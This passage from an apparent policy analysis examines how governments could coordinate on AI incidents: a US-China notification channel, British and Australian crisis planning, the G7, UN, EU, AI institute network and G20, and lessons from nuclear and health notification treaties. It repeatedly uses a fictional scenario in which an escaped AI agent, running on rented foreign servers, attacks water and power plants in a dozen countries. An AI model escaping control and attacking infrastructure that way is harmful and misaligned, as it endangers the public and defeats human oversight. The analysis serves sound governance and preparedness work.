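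Being this candid would be risky for Washington, because Beijing could publish the message and demand compensation. If it did, American officials would say less the next time. The two governments might therefore agree to keep first notices confidential for a few days, while keeping the right to claim damages later. Each has some reason to respect such a rule, since the next agent to escape might be Chinese. Chinese officials would then have to convince an American government whose treasury secretary has already called some Chinese models "dangerous" and said that attackers were using them.

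### What each side wants, and what analysts expect

Trump opposes global AI rules mainly because he thinks they could make the United States lose its lead. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reports that before the September summit he said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", and claimed that this was China's position too. His tone changed after the Shenzhen meeting, when he announced "joint guardrails", but he did not necessarily contradict himself, because he described them as a matter for "the two of us". A president can reject worldwide rules and still want an arrangement with the rival whose AI worries him most, especially if he can easily leave it.

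In Washington, Xi called for more coordination. He said the two countries compete in AI but have even more reasons to cooperate, and should use their strengths "rather than guarding against each other". Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026) also reports that he wanted them to prevent misuse together and keep AI under human control. These aims would make a good basis for an incident channel. They also suit China's interests, because coordination could slow American companies that Chinese companies are trying to catch up with.

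The dispute over computer chips makes Beijing doubt that Washington wants coordination. On November 16, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Beijing sees the United States as asking for trust on AI safety while trying to hold back Chinese AI. Bessent sees no conflict between the two. He argues that America's lead is its best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and in September he said that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race, according to Gonzalez's *US ramps up China rhetoric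 ahead of upcoming meeting* (2026).

The channel can work without either government giving way on chips. Washington and Moscow kept their hotline while aiming thousands of nuclear weapons at each other. The greater danger is that Beijing will suspend the channel in protest against the next set of chip controls, as it suspended the maritime talks in protest over Taiwan. The two sides could reduce this danger by agreeing to continue incident warnings even if the wider AI dialogue stops.

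The channel also needs to survive a change of leaders. The Straits Times reports that Trump told Xi in Shenzhen they would "never have a problem" while the two of them were in charge, but Trump has about two years left in office. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a research institute in Beijing, sees the September agreements on working-level contacts as an effort to make stability more durable (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). Zhu Feng of Nanjing University is more doubtful, telling Bloomberg that summit diplomacy is unlikely to change the substance of the relationship.

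Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him room to approve talks on AI. But Chan calls a grand bargain or an arms-control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He is probably right, because a treaty would require each government to let the other inspect its most valuable technology, and neither has publicly offered to do so. An incident channel would require much less. The leaders could make real progress in Miami by agreeing on a single page that names the two offices, sets a deadline for the first notice and schedules a test message for January.

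Such a page would still cover only two countries. If an American AI agent entered a Chinese network through rented servers in Singapore, Singapore's authorities might be the last to learn of it, even though only they could order the servers disconnected.

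## Who would coordinate a response among many countries?

Singapore could at least order the rented servers disconnected. A country with no frontier developer and none of the machines involved may suffer the damage without any control over its source. Suppose Country D is one of the dozen countries whose water and power plants fail in the fictional attack. Its government can disconnect the plants and block traffic from the suspect addresses. But the company is in Country A, the servers are in Country B, and neither government has to answer D's questions. Banning the model in D would not help, because the agent is attacking from outside the country.

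Most countries are in roughly this position. Britain is a partial exception because Google DeepMind is based in London, though DeepMind's parent company is American. In October 2026 a British minister told Parliament that officials had been working with AI companies and the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). Britain's testers had that access but evidently could lose it, and a smaller country has less to bargain with.

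### Britain's unfinished plan

In February 2026, a member of Parliament asked whether the next National Risk Register, the public list of emergencies that Britain plans for, would include loss of control over AI. Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the 2025 edition mentioned AI as a "chronic risk", and that the science department covered loss of control in a separate register. Another question was about how the government coordinated its preparations for loss of control across departments. In reply, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, described research into the problem but named no coordinating mechanism.

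Which list a risk is on affects what officials prepare. Each risk in the main register has a lead department that works out a reasonable worst case and makes sure someone has planned the response, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026). A chronic risk is a long-term trend, so officials have no single event to rehearse. Defence Online (2026) names five of the seven risks that the government added to the main register in July. Those five include cyberattacks on water and police systems, but not loss of control.

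The same month, Prime Minister Andy Burnham broke up the science department and divided its work among three others. He also created an AI Taskforce that reports to him, according to Verdantix's *Andy Burnham Has Centralized AI Policy Within His Office* (2026). That may speed up decisions, but a system built on lead departments depends on everyone knowing which department now leads the response to an escaped agent.

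On October 12, Narayan said the government was still developing its plans for when AI agents cause serious harm. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) warned that such an incident could move faster and spread wider than the incidents governments are designed to handle. Ministers were also considering how organisations should report near misses.

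Six weeks later, on November 27, attackers hit the ministry that pays British pensions and benefits. Vanguard's *World at AI 'tipping point', UK PM warns* (2026) reports Burnham as saying that the attackers had used AI tools and that officials had followed a "well-rehearsed plan". The ministry took some online services down, and the government said regular payments continued. This is encouraging evidence about Britain's plan for cyberattacks, but it is little evidence about an attack that nobody ordered, in which officials would need a foreign company's records to find the remaining copies of the agent.

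Britain may also lack the legal power to get those records. Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* summarises a September 2025 report by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which concluded that the government lacked the powers it would need to intervene in an AI crisis. TIME reported that the centre wanted officials to be able to compel companies to share information and to restrict public access to models in an emergency. These powers would work well against a company with a London office and many British customers, but much less well against a company with neither or against an open-weight model.

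Britain's largest home defence exercise in decades, planned for 2027, will be a good chance to test the plan. Ministers and hundreds of officials will rehearse for hybrid attacks, which combine methods such as sabotage and hacking. Defence Online presents Russia as the main concern, so the organisers could let players spend the first day blaming Russia for something an escaped AI agent had done.

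### Australia's missing category

Australia's National AI Plan, released in December 2025, leaves AI incidents to the country's existing crisis framework. Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler of Good Ancestors, a charity that campaigns for better disaster planning, object to this in Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*. The framework gives each named hazard its own leadership and national plan, but AI is not a named hazard. The nearest is a cyber incident, an event that affects the "confidentiality, integrity or availability" of systems or data. A chatbot that coaches someone through making a biological weapon affects none of these, so officials might call the wrong people and follow the wrong plan.

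Grundy and Sadler also point out that most AI developers and data-centre operators have never dealt with Australia's emergency managers. They want the government to agree in advance on who can authorise steps such as restricting a model, and to set up lines of communication with other countries, especially the United States. They say China is the only country with a national plan for an AI crisis, because its 2025 emergency plan lists AI security alongside earthquakes and cyberattacks. This gives China too much credit, because listing a hazard does not assign responsibility for responding to it.

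The Medicare breach supports only part of their case. It fits the definition of a cyber incident well enough, but OpenAI's warning went to the wrong inbox. A named contact known to every frontier developer would probably have prevented that mistake, while a new category of hazard would not have.

### Five possible coordinators

National plans cannot reach the company or the servers, so Country D needs help from a larger group. Five existing groups might provide it.

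| Body | Members | What it can order | How fast it can move | Does China take part? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 | Seven rich democracies, with the EU attending | Nothing; each government uses its own laws | Days | No |
| UN Security Council | 15 states, acting for all 193 UN members | Sanctions and other measures that bind every member | A day or several months, depending on the veto | Yes, with a veto |
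| EU | 27 states | The restriction or withdrawal of a model from its market | Hours to call a meeting, longer for legal action | No |
| Network of AI institutes | Ten founding members, including the United States, Britain, the EU, Kenya and Singapore | Nothing | Hours, if a member already has the model | No |
| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Nothing | Weeks | Yes |

The G7 has gone furthest towards rehearsing a response. Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said on October 16 that the group intended to hold tabletop exercises on AI risks, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026). Officials had not set a date. The worry is that AI shortens the time between finding a weakness and exploiting it, and that banks which depend on the same technology suppliers could be hit at the same time. The group's cyber experts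 had already simulated a large cyberattack across its members in May.

Finance ministries are a sensible place to start because they have experience of acting together quickly. In March 2011 the G7 intervened jointly in currency markets a week after Japan's earthquake. But a finance minister usually cannot order an AI company to hand over its logs, and an exercise about banks may not cover who would disconnect a water plant. Country D is also probably not a member of the G7.

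Nearly every country belongs to the UN, and the Security Council can issue orders that bind every government. It can also act quickly. Seventeen days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, it required all states to cut off money for terrorists. In 2020, however, the United States and China argued over whether a resolution on COVID-19 should mention the World Health Organization (WHO), and the Council did not pass one until July 1. An AI emergency that began in either country could easily lead to a similar delay. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) write in the Chatham House paper *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* that the UN also lacks the technical staff to keep up with AI, and that spending cuts are making this worse. The UN's scientific panel studies AI incidents but does not manage them.

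The EU is the only one of the five with legal powers written for AI. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce its rules on the most capable models, and as a last resort it can have a model withdrawn from the European market. Companies that want European customers therefore have good reason to answer its questions. But withdrawal would not stop an agent already running on servers elsewhere, and each member state remains responsible for its own national security. The EU might help countries outside it most by passing on what a company had told it.

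The network of AI safety and security institutes, founded in November 2024, has the people who could examine a rogue model. Its members have tested models together, but the network cannot compel anyone to act, and several members are small. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to give such institutes a formal role in responding to crises. Burnham has offered the British institute's expertise to other countries, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. That expertise could help Country D more than attending a summit would, provided the companies let the institute share what it learned from them.

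Burnham also wants the G20, which Britain will lead in 2027, to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The G20 includes both the United States and China, and neither has a formal veto. But it works by consensus and has no permanent staff to respond in an emergency. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

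The only body with the technical staff excludes China, so several bodies would have to share the work. The institutes could judge the evidence, the G7 and EU could put pressure on companies, and a body closer to the UN could warn every country. The US and China would also have their own channel. This arrangement could fail if each of the four or five bodies assumed that another had warned Country D.

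### Two treaties that require a warning

Governments have twice dealt with a similar problem by making notification a legal duty. The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident covers radiation, and the International Health Regulations (2005) cover disease.

| | Nuclear convention | Health regulations |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Tell the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the states at risk about an accident that may send a significant amount of radiation across a border | Tell the WHO about any event that may be an international health emergency |
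| Deadline | "Forthwith" | 48 hours to assess an urgent event, then 24 hours to report it |
| Enforcement | No penalties | No penalties, though the WHO may share what it knows if a government will not cooperate |
| A hard test | Radioactive ruthenium over Europe in 2017 | COVID-19 in early 2020 |

The reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on April 26, 1986, and the Soviet government did not tell its neighbours. Two days later, detectors at a Swedish nuclear plant picked up radioactive particles on a worker's shoes. Moscow admitted the accident that evening, after Swedish diplomats began asking questions. Governments adopted the convention exactly five months after the explosion, and the Soviet Union, the United States and China all signed it.

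The convention requires each state to name a contact point that can be reached at all hours. States may choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons, an exception that probably made it easier for the nuclear powers to sign. An AI version might need a similar exception for military systems, but states could then keep some of the most dangerous accidents secret.

In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that its plant there was responsible, and no government reported an accident. The amounts outside Russia were too small to hurt anyone, so the duty to report may not have applied. If the threshold is harm abroad, a government doesn't have to report a near miss, much as California's law didn't require the Hugging Face attack to be reported.

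The health regulations have clearer deadlines, but these did not ensure that information was shared promptly in early 2020. On December 31, 2019, the WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases from a public notice by Wuhan's health authority and from a website that tracks outbreaks. It asked China for details on January 1 and received them on January 3, although the rules call for an initial reply within 24 hours. Journalists later found that Chinese government laboratories had decoded the virus's genome more than a week before anyone published it. The WHO's advisers were divided when they met on January 22 and 23, and it did not declare an emergency until January 30.

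China's delays were only part of the failure, because many governments did little in February even though the WHO had already given its strongest warning. An independent panel that reviewed the response called February a lost month. Those governments had the information but did not think it was serious enough to act on. Government A and Government B disagreed about the same question when they looked at the same logs.

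Those who obey a duty to report can also suffer for it. When South Africa reported the omicron variant in November 2021, other countries banned flights from southern Africa within days. A government that reports that one of its companies has lost control of an AI agent could expect similar harm, such as foreign customers dropping the company's products. An AI treaty might therefore need the other countries to promise something in return, such as not imposing a trade ban solely because of a prompt report.

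Deadlines like these are too long for AI, even if every government meets them. A government that used all 72 hours would have reported the attack on Hugging Face at about the time it ended. But both treaties benefited greatly from outsiders who noticed the danger themselves, and Country D could help in the same way. The twelve countries with failing plants each have their own logs. If they compare them in the first few hours, they may be able to show that one program is behind all the attacks before either A or B has admitted anything.

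### Whether it takes a disaster

Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that governments will agree to such coordination in normal times. The United States sees no reason to restrict its industry through a treaty, China will not let outsiders inspect confidential models, and smaller countries want access to AI more than limits on it. They think rapid progress may become possible only when a crisis makes inaction too damaging, because a crisis shortens the time for decisions and weakens the people who would normally block them.

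Chernobyl is the strongest evidence for this view. Cold War governments that had avoided binding rules on nuclear accidents agreed to a convention within five months of the disaster. But the drafters worked from voluntary guidelines on reporting accidents that the IAEA had published in 1985, and the convention only required governments to report what had happened.

COVID-19 did far more damage than Chernobyl, yet the WHO's members took until May 2025 to adopt a pandemic agreement, and they left the hardest part, on sharing samples of dangerous germs, for later talks. By then the United States had decided to leave the organisation. The comparison is a little unfair because the pandemic agreement required much more of countries, but it shows that a catastrophe can drive rivals apart, especially when each blames the other for it. Rivals could easily blame each other for an AI disaster of uncertain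 origin.

Events since March have also weakened the claim slightly. The United States and China agreed on their incident channel without a catastrophe, although the attack on Hugging Face may have helped. This suggests that countries can agree on a telephone line without a crisis, though they may still need one to agree on inspections or limits on development.

Even if countries will only coordinate after a crisis, the treaty drafts and communication channels have to exist beforehand. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend drafting treaty texts in separate modules that governments could adopt quickly, and setting up back channels between diplomats and between experts. They warn that the opportunity to act will not last, because attention will shift and established interests will regain their influence. They also expect that unprepared governments will have to live with rules that others wrote.

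Country D should therefore care about the drafting even if it expects no treaty soon. One of Burnham's aims for the Manchester Compact is that developers report incidents quickly and that governments and the public know about the risks. If the text doesn't say which governments, a developer could comply by telling only its own.
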